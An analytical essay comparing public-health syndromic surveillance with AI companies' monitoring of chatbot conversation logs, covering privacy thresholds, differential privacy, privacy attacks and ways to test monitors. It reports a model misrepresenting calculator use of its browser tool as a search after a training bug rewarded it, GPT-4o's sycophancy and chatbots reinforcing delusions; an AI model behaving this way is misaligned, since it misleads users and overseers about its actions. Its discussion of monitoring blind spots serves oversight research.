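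The software in this design counts only 13 syndromes, using fixed lists of diagnosis codes. To count anything else, the organisers have to change the software at every site. A central database of free text is less private but far better for finding something nobody has named.

### The two modes of Anthropic Insights

Many health departments let their own staff see more detailed data than they share with outsiders. *The Impact of a Case of Ebola Virus Disease* mentions agreements with 106 hospitals in north Texas that give a county health department detailed records, but require it to aggregate the data and remove anything that identifies a patient before sharing them with outsiders. Anthropic Insights similarly has a research mode with strict privacy protections and a safety mode with fewer.

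In research mode, Tamkin and colleagues describe four layers of protection:

1. The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to leave out private information.
2. The tool discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
3. The model that describes each cluster has the same instructions to leave out private information.
4. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

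"Private" covers individuals and small groups, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15. When Tamkin and colleagues checked the results for 5,000 conversations, they found no cluster that revealed private information, though they don't claim that any one layer of protection is perfect.

The layers also hide some useful facts. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the tool may miss clusters about public figures or organisations. If a chatbot began repeating a false accusation against one politician, the summaries might mention only "questions about politics". When it was published in 2024, the tool also didn't support analysis by geography, so analysts couldn't have looked for a rise in one country the way New York looks for a rise in one neighbourhood.

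Safety mode removes the minimum cluster size and skips the final check for private information. Staff can trace its results to individual accounts, which they must do before banning anyone. They can also run it on some of the traffic from developers who connect their own software to Claude, but some accounts are excluded, such as those of trusted organisations whose data Anthropic has agreed not to keep. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says only a small number of authorised staff can view the results.

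Privacy protection hinders detection much less for Anthropic's safety team than for anyone else, because the team can look at a cluster of five conversations and read them if they appear to break the rules. Neither the company's researchers nor outsiders can do this.

That division may still leave a gap. The safety investigations that Tamkin and colleagues describe mostly looked for users who broke the rules. When a chatbot flatters its users or encourages them to depend on it, nobody has broken a rule, and researchers studying how people use the chatbot may be more likely to notice. Anthropic's researchers report any misuse they find to the safety team, but they can't report a cluster too small for them to see.

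### A harm below the minimum

The effect of a minimum size is easy to calculate. Suppose the minimum is 50 conversations, a figure chosen only for illustration. A researcher samples 250,000 conversations, and a new harm occurs in 1 of every 10,000. The sample should contain

250,000 × 1/10,000 = 25

conversations with the harm. Even if the tool recognises all 25 and puts them in a cluster of their own, it will discard the cluster. Chance would raise the number to 50 in fewer than 1 in 100,000 such samples, so the researcher could repeat the study every week for years and never see the harm.

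In general, a harm can be expected to reach the minimum only if

p ≥ m / N

where p is the share of conversations with the harm, m is the minimum and N is the size of the sample. With these numbers, p has to be at least 1 in 5,000. In *Who's in Charge?*, users had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values in 0.018% of conversations. A sample of 250,000 would contain about 45 of those, just under the minimum.

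New York's health department had no such rule for its own staff. With a minimum of ten, they would not have seen the nine people who complained after drinking tainted coffee.

A larger sample helps. With 500,000 conversations, the expected number is 50, so the harm would reach the minimum about half the time. With about 620,000, it would do so 95% of the time. But the tool also requires a minimum number of accounts. If a chatbot is reinforcing people's delusions, a few of them may talk to it every day, and 100 conversations might come from only 20 people, so the tool could most easily miss the users who are most seriously affected.

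A better solution is to narrow the sample first. Suppose the harm occurs only in conversations about relationships, which make up 2% of the total. If 1 in 200 of those conversations involves the harm, a sample of 250,000 of them would contain about 1,250 cases. The minimum would not be an obstacle, but the researcher would have to suspect relationship advice before looking.

Minimums also limit how finely a researcher can divide the results. Anthropic hides both clusters and overlaps between two clusters when they are too small. A search like the one in MUSES, which looks at every combination of age, sex and hospital, depends on small overlaps like these.

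A hidden number can sometimes be calculated from the ones shown. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% of users show low frustration and 29% medium, so anyone can work out that the one remaining user was highly frustrated. Anthropic doesn't consider this a breach of privacy unless it reveals something about an identifiable person or organisation.

### Three studies by outsiders

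The three outside groups that studied Claude in the spring of 2026 had to work within the research mode. They were a lab at Stanford University, another at the University of Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each study used about 250,000 conversations from April and May, none of them from business customers or developers who use Claude through their own software.

The groups chose their research questions, and Anthropic ran the tool and paid for it. The researchers received counts, percentages and descriptions of clusters, but never saw a conversation. Under the contracts, Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, information that might help people misuse Claude, company secrets and accuracy. It could not stop them from publishing embarrassing results. Anthropic asked for some corrections to how the groups described the tool, and it has published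 the data they received.

Before handing over the results, Anthropic's staff read every cluster description and edited or removed some of them:

| Group | Subject | Clusters edited or removed | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | How people divide work with Claude | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | How users feel and how Claude behaves | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | How much time Claude saves programmers | 1.8% | 2.96% |

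These are small shares, and Anthropic told the researchers why it had changed or removed each cluster. It kept most descriptions of misuse, such as requests for help with a forbidden activity, but removed those that explained how users had got around its safeguards. That is a sensible precaution, but outsiders therefore can't use these data to judge how the safeguards fail. The percentages also leave out clusters below the minimum size, which the tool had dropped before anyone reviewed the results.

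Anthropic then asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to break the protections. They had the cluster descriptions, two weeks and $1,000 of credit for using Claude. Anthropic asked them to act as a competent outsider would, searching public records, social media and other open sources. They would have succeeded if they had linked a person to a conversation, or worked out something sensitive about a person, a small group or an organisation. In some cases, narrowing a cluster down to 20 real people would have been enough. Anthropic considers that much more serious for a cluster about ending a relationship than for one about swimming.

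The specialists identified nobody. They linked one cluster to a popular piece of open-source software because the cluster's description contained some of the software's distinctive wording. Many unrelated people use that software, so the link exposed no one. But Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies, in case the same thing happens with a less widely used tool.

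This would make rare harms even harder for outsiders to find. If the minimum went from 50 to 200, a harm would probably have to occur in at least 1 in 1,250 conversations to appear in a sample of 250,000. The most common severe problem in *Who's in Charge?*, a risk of distorting the user's view of reality, occurred slightly less often than that, in about 1 in 1,300. Larger samples could make up for the higher minimum, but Anthropic has not announced any.

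### Attacks and leaks

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) had more success against the tool's protections. In *CLIOPATRA*, a study for the NeurIPS conference, they attacked a copy of the tool on their own computers and recovered medical details from up to 65% of the invented patient conversations they targeted. Fewer conversations were vulnerable when the tool processed more of them at once.

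Anthropic considers attacks that rely on planted conversations possible but impractical, for much the same reasons it doubts anyone could skew a study that way. An attacker wouldn't know when to act or what question the researchers were asking, and any planted conversations that were picked in the random sample would still have to get past automated and human review.

Annamalai and colleagues don't think this settles the matter. A researcher who helps design a study knows the question in advance, and their friends might too. The team cites reports that some groups already send AI companies huge numbers of conversations from automated accounts. It also thinks an audit is most useful when it assumes a stronger attacker than anyone expects to face. The Imperial College specialists worked only from finished results, so their failure to identify anyone is little evidence that this kind of attack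 would fail.

The privacy risk depends on who sees the results. An attacker gains nothing from a cluster description that only a few safety staff will read. Publishing results or sharing them with many researchers makes an attack more worthwhile, so a company that lets outsiders check its work in these ways needs stronger privacy protection.

Descriptions can also leak private information without any attack, if they quote users. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable phrases in many of 3,000 artificial conversations. Software then grouped the conversations and described each cluster by quoting examples. Of the 52 clusters that contained a planted phrase, 50 had descriptions that leaked one.

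Mehta then added two protections, which hid clusters of fewer than 25 conversations and deleted anything in the descriptions that looked like an email address, a phone number or a planted phrase. The leaks stopped, but the number of published clusters fell 41%, from 54 to 32.

Mehta didn't test the two protections separately, but they seem to have done very different things. All 32 remaining clusters contained planted phrases. In the first test, all but two of the 52 clusters with planted phrases leaked, so if the clusters stayed the same, at least 30 of the 32 would have leaked again without the deletions. The minimum size caused the entire loss of clusters and apparently prevented few leaks in those that remained. The deletions worked perfectly partly because Mehta knew what the planted phrases looked like. Real conversations contain identifying details that simple patterns won't catch,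 such as a description of someone's job and home town.

The 22 hidden clusters held only about 7% of the planted phrases, and so probably a similar share of the conversations. If a company reported only how much data its minimum removed, the loss could look trivial even though two-fifths of the topics had disappeared.

Anthropic's tool paraphrases instead of quoting, so it should leak much less than Mehta's first version. Mehta's test is still a reason to work on the wording of descriptions before raising the minimum, and Anthropic plans to do both.

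### Differential privacy

All these protections rely on testing, and a test can't rule out an attack nobody has tried. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that doesn't depend on guessing what an attacker will do. It requires the published results to be almost as likely with any one person's data as without it, so the results reveal very little about that person. Software achieves this by adding random noise.

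Formally, a method M is differentially private if, for any two sets of data x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible results E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11. If ε is 5, the maximum factor is about 148, a much weaker guarantee.

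The definition puts a hard limit on finding rare harms. Suppose ε is 0.1 and a new harm has occurred in five conversations. Removing all five can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. So if the system raises an alarm 1% of the time when there is no harm, it can raise one at most 1.65% of the time when the harm is there. No algorithm that meets the definition can do better, because protecting each conversation this strongly also largely hides a group of five.

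Google's Urania, by Liu and colleagues, applies differential privacy to the kind of clustering that Anthropic does. It adds noise when it chooses cluster centres and when it measures the size of each cluster, then drops clusters whose noisy size is too small. For each conversation in a sample, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes each cluster's description receives only the most common keywords, not the conversations, so it cannot quote a conversation.

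Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Anthropic's tool on a public collection of chats. They measured what share of the topics found by the simplified tool also appeared in Urania's results. The ε in this table is the total for all of Urania's steps:

| Privacy | ε | Share of topics found |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 91% |
| Very low | 17 | 72% |
| Low | 14 | 46% |
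| Medium | 8 | 27% |
| High | 5 | 8% |

The "high" setting loses more than nine-tenths of the topics, even though its privacy guarantee is weak by the standard of the earlier example. The number of clusters falls from about 3,700 at the very low setting to 300. Moving from the very low setting to the next one removes only 11% of the clusters but 36% of the topics. Liu and colleagues suspect that the method systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, but they can't tell from their test which ones. Small and unusual topics are the most likely to be lost.

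Liu and colleagues mostly blame the lost topics on the private version of k-means, which puts many centres in places where there are few conversations or none. A better clustering method might therefore recover some of those topics. The noise in the counts is a smaller problem. At Urania's setting for cluster sizes, it usually changes a count by no more than two, so a cluster of 25 would still be counted as about 25.

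The keywords also make it harder to find new harms. The list has about 200 entries, and a phrase usually has to be common enough to get on it. In the earlier example of a chatbot that rates people's partners, "loyalty score" would probably not be on the list, and the description would mention relationships and trust.

AI judges preferred Urania's descriptions to the simplified tool's in 62–70% of comparisons, but both kinds were poor. When a judge scored each kind separately from 1 to 5, both averaged below 1.4. The comparisons also didn't account for the topics that had disappeared from the results.

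Urania's guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each person. Someone who has discussed an illness in ten conversations has a much weaker guarantee, because the ε for all ten together is ten times as large. Liu and colleagues leave user-level protection to future work.

Differential privacy is better suited to counting known harms than to finding new ones. If a company publishes how many conversations a fixed classifier flagged each week, adding a little noise will hardly change a count in the thousands. To find new harms, it makes more sense to let a few people see detailed data under strict rules, as health departments and Anthropic do.

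### Who should hold the logs

That arrangement depends heavily on who those few people are. A public health agency didn't cause the outbreaks it looks for and has little reason to hide them. But the people who can see the smallest clusters in chatbot logs work for the company that made the chatbot, and they may lose money if they find something wrong with it.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies face competitive pressure not to publish data about their users, even when publication would be in the public interest. Anthropic says that real oversight needs outside researchers who ask their own questions. Its pilot did move in that direction, since the contracts let the researchers publish results the company might dislike. But Anthropic chose groups it already knew and trusted, and its own staff made the final decision about which data to share. The researchers also relied on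 Claude to answer their questions about Claude, and nobody outside the company could check the answers against the conversations.

One alternative is to give the logs to a public agency, which would have no product to protect and could compare several companies. But chatbot logs are far more revealing than a clinical note such as "SOB" (shortness of breath). They contain confessions, business plans, and political opinions that a government might want to use against people. Keeping a second copy would also increase the risk of theft. And the agency couldn't correct the chatbot itself, so it would have to pass every finding back to the company.

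The system Lazarus and colleagues describe suggests a better compromise, though nobody appears to have tried it with chatbot logs. The company would keep the conversations, and an outside body would decide what to count. In the health system, the organisers write the software and give each provider the source code so its staff can check that no private data leak out. An AI company could likewise inspect and run a classifier that somebody else wrote. The outside body would receive the counts every week, including the small ones, on condition that it didn't publish them.

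The outside body would also need a way to follow up. If a count looked worrying, it could ask for summaries of the cases without names. If those were worrying too, it could ask for a few of the conversations. American law lets health officials make such requests. The researchers in Anthropic's pilot had only a contract, which gave them no right to see a conversation, however alarming the cluster. A company could grant that right voluntarily, but it could also withdraw it after an embarrassing discovery, so a law would be more dependable. The law would have to say when the outside body may ask for conversations and forbid it to use them for anything other than following up.

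This arrangement would still be weaker than New York's at finding harms that nobody has named, because the outside body would mostly count what it had thought to ask about and would have to rely on the company's own clustering for the rest. With the company's cooperation, it could at least test how well the clustering works by adding 25 artificial conversations about an invented harm to a sample of 250,000 and checking whether the safety team found the harm without being told what it was.

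## Has this kind of monitoring found harms first?

Watching symptoms or chatbot logs is most useful if it gives earlier warning than a doctor, a user or a journalist would. Researchers have spent more than twenty years testing whether disease surveillance does this, and there is little good evidence that it finds outbreaks first. The few documented AI cases are mixed.

### The sceptics' case

In 2003 the epidemiologist Arthur Reingold published "If syndromic surveillance is the answer, what is the question?" American health departments were adopting the new systems quickly, and few people had measured how well they worked. In *Ambulatory-Care Diagnoses as Potential Indicators of Outbreaks of Gastrointestinal Illness*, Yih, Abrams and colleagues cite Reingold on the need to evaluate such systems, which cost money to run and raise false alarms that staff must respond to. In *Evaluating Detection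 and Diagnostic Decision Support Systems for Bioterrorism Response*, Bravata, Sundaram and colleagues (2004) found 78 systems that might help in a biological attack. Only 35 had been evaluated, and only four had figures for both sensitivity and specificity (how often a system correctly raises no alarm).

Stoto, a statistician then at the research organisation RAND, and two colleagues examined whether syndromic surveillance was worth the effort in a study published in 2004. They simulated outbreaks and called the results "sobering", a word Fricker and Rolka (2006) quote in *Protecting against Biological Terrorism*. Stoto sets out the wider argument in an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

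If each of America's roughly 3,000 counties had one system that raised a false alarm once every thousand days, the country would have about three false alarms a day. Raising the threshold or waiting for more data would reduce that number, but the systems would then miss more outbreaks or detect them later.

An outbreak also has to be fairly large before the software can detect it. One simulation added cases to the flu-symptom counts of a typical city hospital. Nine extra cases over two days, three times the daily average, gave only about a 50% chance of an alarm. When 18 extra cases were spread over nine days, even the best method needed all nine days to reach a 50% chance. These figures apply outside the flu season. An attack that caused flu-like symptoms would be harder to detect in winter.

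Investigating an alarm also takes time. If a hospital has 55 cases instead of the expected 50, nobody can tell which five are the extra ones, so staff have to look into all 55. Health departments often wait a day or two to see whether the rise continues, which uses up some of the time they gained from the early alarm.

But a very large outbreak would be obvious without any software. The systems are therefore useful only for outbreaks big enough to detect but too small to be obvious, and Stoto thinks that range may be narrow.

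Finally, an early warning is useful only if officials can act on it. If 90 people breathe in anthrax, which doesn't spread from person to person, all of them have been exposed before the first one falls ill. A warning then helps only if officials can find and treat them quickly. If 24 people catch smallpox and would infect 72 others, officials who act as late as the tenth day could still prevent some or all of those 72 infections.

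Buckeridge, Owens and colleagues (2006) warn in *Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak* that starting treatment one day later could lead to thousands more deaths. In their simulations, syndromic surveillance could detect a substantial proportion of outbreaks before doctors did, but only if it also raised false alarms.

Stoto concluded that nobody had yet shown the systems to be effective for early warning of an attack, not that they couldn't work. In *Syndromic Surveillance and Bioterrorism-related Epidemics*, Buehler, Berkelman and colleagues (2003) wrote that whether the systems would give earlier warning than alert doctors "remains unknown". Dembek, Cochrane and Pavlin, who ran such systems, replied in a 2004 letter. They thought the article was mostly well done but worried that readers would conclude that hospital-based surveillance was ineffective.

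### What New York's alarms led to

New York's health department reviewed all 236 alarms its system raised for vomiting or diarrhoea between November 2001 and August 2004 (Balter, Weiss and colleagues, *Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City*).

Of these alarms, 138 were for clusters at one hospital or in one area, and none revealed an outbreak. The other 98 were citywide, and 73 of them came during the yearly waves of norovirus and rotavirus. One citywide rise in diarrhoea, after the blackout of August 2003, was probably real, although nobody found the cause. Staff linked no other citywide alarm to an outbreak.

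So most of the citywide alarms reflected real illness, but the kind that comes every year. The system also didn't always provide the earliest evidence. When the city warned doctors about a wave of stomach illness in November 2002, it also had evidence from infected stool specimens that patients had given before the first citywide alarm.

Some of the local alarms may have been real outbreaks that staff couldn't confirm. The department had written records for only 20 of the 236 alarms. Patients had usually gone home by the time an alarm appeared, and their charts said little about what they had eaten or whom they had met. In February 2004, after a citywide rise, the department sent specimen kits for 20 children to five clinics. It got specimens back from ten of the children, but many of the specimens were unusable. Four tested positive for norovirus, but the results arrived six weeks after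 the investigation began.

Balter and colleagues also checked whether the system had detected outbreaks that the department learned of in other ways. It had detected none of the 49, each of which had made more than ten people ill.

| Why there was no alarm | Outbreaks |
|---|---|
| Few or no patients went to an emergency department | 36 |
| Many patients were visitors who fell ill after leaving the city | 2 |
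| Patients went to hospitals outside the system | 3 |
| Patients arrived over several days or weeks | 3 |
| Hospitals recorded patients as a group, for example as "school incident" | 2 |
| A combination of the previous three problems | 2 |
| No reason given | 1 |

Better statistics would not have helped with most of these, because the patients were not in the data. In the school outbreak that the system missed, 65 children had gone to one hospital that didn't send data. When the department later obtained that hospital's records and reran the analysis, the software found six cases of diarrhoea in the school's postcode, compared with an expected 0.2. Even with those records, staff would probably have ignored the alarm, because many other clusters had been as large.

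Combining vomiting with diarrhoea, and looking at school-age children separately, would have made the rise clearer. But when the department tried every combination of four age groups and three stomach syndromes, it got 296 more alarms a year. Balter and colleagues concluded that the system had so far worked more as a backup to doctors' reports than as an early warning.

### Why other tests disagree

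Yih and colleagues got a similar result in Minnesota. They compared two years of visits to one health plan's doctors with 110 outbreaks of stomach illness already known to the state. At the lowest threshold, the software raised 58 alarms, and 14 of the outbreaks had an alarm nearby at about the right time, which was no more than would be expected by chance. The health department looked into the three strongest matches and rejected all of them, so the system had not found any outbreak with certainty. The plan covered only about 8% of the area's population, and most people with a stomach bug never see a doctor.

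Stoto's essay describes a much more favourable test. One group of experts identified 15 real outbreaks in 23 months of data from five metropolitan areas, and four research teams then searched the same data without knowing what the experts had found. With thresholds that gave a false alarm every two to six weeks, each team's best methods found all eight respiratory outbreaks. The teams typically found six of the seven stomach outbreaks, one to three days after they began.

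The choice of outbreaks probably explains much of the difference. The experts picked outbreaks they could see in the data, whereas New York and Minnesota started with outbreaks that people had reported, most of which left little or no trace in the data. The favourable test shows that software can find a visible rise quickly, but not that it would do so before a doctor reported the outbreak.

Meckawy, Stuckler and colleagues (2022) reached a positive conclusion in a later review, *Effectiveness of early warning systems in the detection of infectious diseases outbreaks*. They examined 68 studies of many kinds of systems, including some that depend on confirmed diagnoses. They counted 42 studies in which a system worked well on its own and 16 in which it usefully supplemented other surveillance. In Italy, emergency-department data crossed the alarm threshold for measles 54 days before the first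 official report. In Australia, however, laboratory reports showed a rise in whooping cough a week before emergency visits for coughs did.

These totals are weak evidence that the systems find outbreaks first. Meckawy and colleagues acknowledge that some studies called a system effective although it had detected no outbreak, and that others never compared their system with existing surveillance. Most of the studies were retrospective. The review also left out small events such as food poisoning at a school, the kind New York's system missed. It counts Google Flu Trends as a success, citing a 2009 article that predates the system's worst overestimates.

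### The defenders' reply

Smith and colleagues, a group that includes people who commissioned, built and used England's systems, argue that early detection is only one purpose of those systems. They also value the systems for following an event that everyone knows about, measuring its size, and reassuring officials when nothing is happening. Fricker and Rolka call following and measuring a known event "situational awareness", which means helping officials manage an outbreak after someone has found it.

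During the 2009 flu pandemic, England's disease surveillance systems showed how the illness was spreading and how much work it was causing for health services. After England began vaccinating babies against rotavirus, the systems helped to show that fewer people were seeing a doctor for stomach illness. An AI company could use its logs in the same way to check whether a correction to its chatbot had worked.

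Reassurance is harder to judge, because a lack of alarms is reassuring only if the system would have detected a problem. New York used its data to reassure officials after the anthrax attacks of 2001 and during the Republican convention of 2004. The data could rule out a large citywide rise in illness. But the system missed 49 outbreaks out of 49, so it could offer almost no reassurance about a single school or restaurant. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that there is little research on what such systems cannot detect, and want operators to be clearer about these limits.

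This is a good argument for keeping the systems, but anyone who makes it largely concedes the sceptics' point about finding outbreaks first. For the same reason, an AI company probably shouldn't abandon log monitoring just because users or journalists often notice a new harm sooner.

### Calculator hacking

OpenAI's best example of a new problem found in logs is calculator hacking, in which a model used its browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. A training bug had rewarded superficial use of the tool. Calculator hacking was the most common misbehaviour of GPT-5.1 Thinking, for which OpenAI's data from actual use begin on 12 November 2025.

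That finding was about real conversations after the release. On 16 June 2026, OpenAI added that Deployment Simulation, its method of replaying old conversations with a new model, "would have surfaced" the behaviour before the release. In the same post, OpenAI makes the stronger claim that the method "was able to surface calculator hacking before release". But OpenAI made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 retrospectively, so the claim is about what the method could have done. OpenAI doesn't say in the post when anyone first noticed the problem, or whether a search of the logs, an employee or a user found it.

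Still, log monitoring should be good at finding this kind of problem. A user who gets a plausible answer and a note that the model has searched the web has no reason to complain. Each user sees only their own conversations, so a fault could affect a million people without being obvious to any of them. The sceptics' argument that large outbreaks are obvious without monitoring is therefore weaker for chatbots than for hospitals.

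OpenAI examined about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and identified only one new kind of misalignment, calculator hacking. There may have been few others, or the search may have missed them. OpenAI also designed the search to find only new ways in which the model misbehaved, not harms that arise when the model follows its rules.

OpenAI's other search, which starts from conversations that upset the user, has found more varied problems. In one case, a user felt a strong earthquake and asked where it was centred, and ChatGPT confidently described a different earthquake because its sources were out of date. But OpenAI says most of the problems in this group would also break its published rules for its models, so these finds, though useful, are mostly new examples of kinds of fault the company already knew about.

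Anthropic's discovery of the search-spam network is a clearer success. Its staff found the network through clusters of conversations, apparently without an outside tip. However, this case involved people misusing the chatbot rather than the chatbot harming its users.

### Who noticed GPT-4o's flattery?

OpenAI's expert testers were the first to suspect a problem with the GPT-4o update, before it had produced any ordinary logs. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April 2025. Over the weekend, users posted examples of absurd flattery on social media, and on Sunday OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote publicly that recent updates had made the model too sycophantic.

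OpenAI says it was watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. It doesn't separate what staff saw in the logs from what users told them, and it doesn't mention any automatic alarm. It is therefore unclear whether users or the company noticed the problem first after the release, but people seem to have noticed it before any software did.

OpenAI also had misleading signals, such as the approval of early users. It had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later said this may have made the flattery worse, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable reply. A monitor that treated good ratings as a sign of safety might have shown an improvement as the problem grew.

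### How chatbot-linked delusions came to light

In 2023, years before the public reports of chatbot-linked delusions, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in the journal Schizophrenia Bulletin whether chatbots would cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. He was predicting a harm rather than reporting cases.

The first publicly known warnings to OpenAI came from users. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Altman and other leaders had received many strange emails that March. The senders described extraordinary conversations in which ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did and explained the mysteries of the universe. The public learned of the problem mainly from users' families. In early May, after a discussion on Reddit, Rolling Stone published accounts from people who said ChatGPT had drawn their partners or relatives into spiritual fantasies.

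In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. In October it published estimates of how common such signs were among users.

OpenAI had the conversations all along, but according to the same New York Times report, its investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence campaigns, and the company was not yet searching for signs of psychological distress. So this case doesn't show that log monitoring failed to detect delusions, because OpenAI wasn't using it to look for them.

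Anthropic's data suggest that a search might have found signs of harm early. *Who's in Charge?* found that signs of a chatbot weakening users' judgement became more common from late 2024. But the sharpest rise came around June 2025, after the first press reports. The researchers also did the analysis much later, with categories they had chosen for the purpose. It is unclear whether someone watching the figures in March 2025 would have seen enough to worry.

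The logs were far more useful for measuring the problem than for discovering it. A journalist could interview a dozen families, but only the company could estimate how many of its hundreds of millions of users showed the same signs.

### Why the public record is biased

Nobody can calculate a success rate from these cases, because AI companies decide which of their discoveries to publish. A company has more reason to describe a spam network it caught than a harm it noticed but was slow to fix, or a year of alarms that led to nothing. It may also keep some discoveries secret because the details would help people misuse the chatbot.

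The bias can also make log monitoring look worse than it is. If a company finds and fixes a fault quickly, the public may never hear of it. Journalists learn mostly about harms that a victim or a relative can recognise and describe. Few users could have reported calculator hacking, for example, and newspapers would probably not have covered it.

Disease surveillance has a milder version of this problem. Smith and colleagues say that much of the published work covers incidents the systems detected or how incidents affected people's health. But New York and Minnesota also published their failures. They could do so because health departments had separate lists of outbreaks to compare with the alarms, but no comparable list of chatbot harms exists.

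An AI company could make its record more credible by logging each alarm on the day it appears, recording what staff decided, and letting an outside auditor see the whole list. OpenAI has done something similar by publicly registering its forecasts for GPT-5.4. A dated list would show which alarms came before the first complaint, including those that turned out to be false.

### Planting harms in the logs

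The most direct way to test a monitor is to plant artificial harms in the logs, much as researchers in Seattle did with simulated outbreaks. This works for new harms as well as familiar ones, as long as the people who invent the harms don't tell the people who run the monitor what they are.

A good test would vary how many conversations contain the harm and how quickly that number grows. One planted harm might appear in 400 conversations on a single day, and another in five conversations the first week and ten the next. Several people and several models should write the conversations, since 25 chats by the same author might form a cluster only because they sound alike. Some weeks should contain no planted harm, so the testers can count false alarms and staff can't assume there is always something to find.

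One success would prove very little. Even if a company planted 40 harms and found 30, its true detection rate for harms of that kind could plausibly be from about 60% to 86%. It would need to plant more harms to measure precisely how well it detects small or slow ones.

Outsiders could run a version of this test on WildChat without access to private logs. But OpenAI's experiments with WildChat showed that its chats are a poorer guide to tasks in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself, so a monitor that did well on WildChat might still miss new harms in those tasks.

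### Judging alarms without knowing their source

A company could test whether a monitor's ordinary alarms are useful by having its safety staff rate a mixture of items blind, as in the first MUSES trial. Planted harms can't show this.

The mixture should include the monitor's alarms, user complaints, problems that employees noticed, and clusters picked at random. All of them would need the same format, because staff could otherwise easily tell an angry email from a cluster description. If staff rated the alarms no higher than the random clusters, reviewing the alarms would be a waste of their time. If they rated the alarms as highly as the complaints, and the two covered different problems, the monitor would be useful even if it was seldom the first to find a harm.

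This test can't show harms that every source missed, and reviewers may not recognise an unfamiliar harm. A second group could rate the same items a year later, when more is known, again without being told where each one came from.

### Looking back at known harms

A company could also test its monitor on logs from before now well-known harms, such as flattery and delusions, became public. It would have to fix the thresholds beforehand and give the monitor only the data available on each date. The labelling model should also date from the same period as the logs, because a model trained in 2026 has probably read about chatbot-linked delusions and might find them in logs from early 2025 when a model of that time would not.

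The rule for what counts as a match needs just as much care. Suppose testers accept an alarm in any of 50 related clusters during the eight weeks before the first news report. That allows 400 chances for a match. If each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, independent of the others, the probability of at least one is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

so even a useless monitor would almost always seem to have given early warning.

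Yih and colleagues tested whether alarms in Minnesota matched outbreaks only by chance. They shuffled the alarms' dates and places 999 times and counted the matches in each shuffled version. The comparison showed that chance could explain the alarms near 14 outbreaks. An AI company could run the same test by shuffling the dates and topics of its alarms.

The testers also have to decide which event an alarm must precede to count as early. An alarm about delusions in April 2025 would have come before the Rolling Stone article but after the emails to Altman. They should also measure the time until staff would have had enough evidence to act, not just until the first statistical alarm. If an alarm comes two weeks before the first complaint but takes three weeks to confirm, it gives staff no head start.
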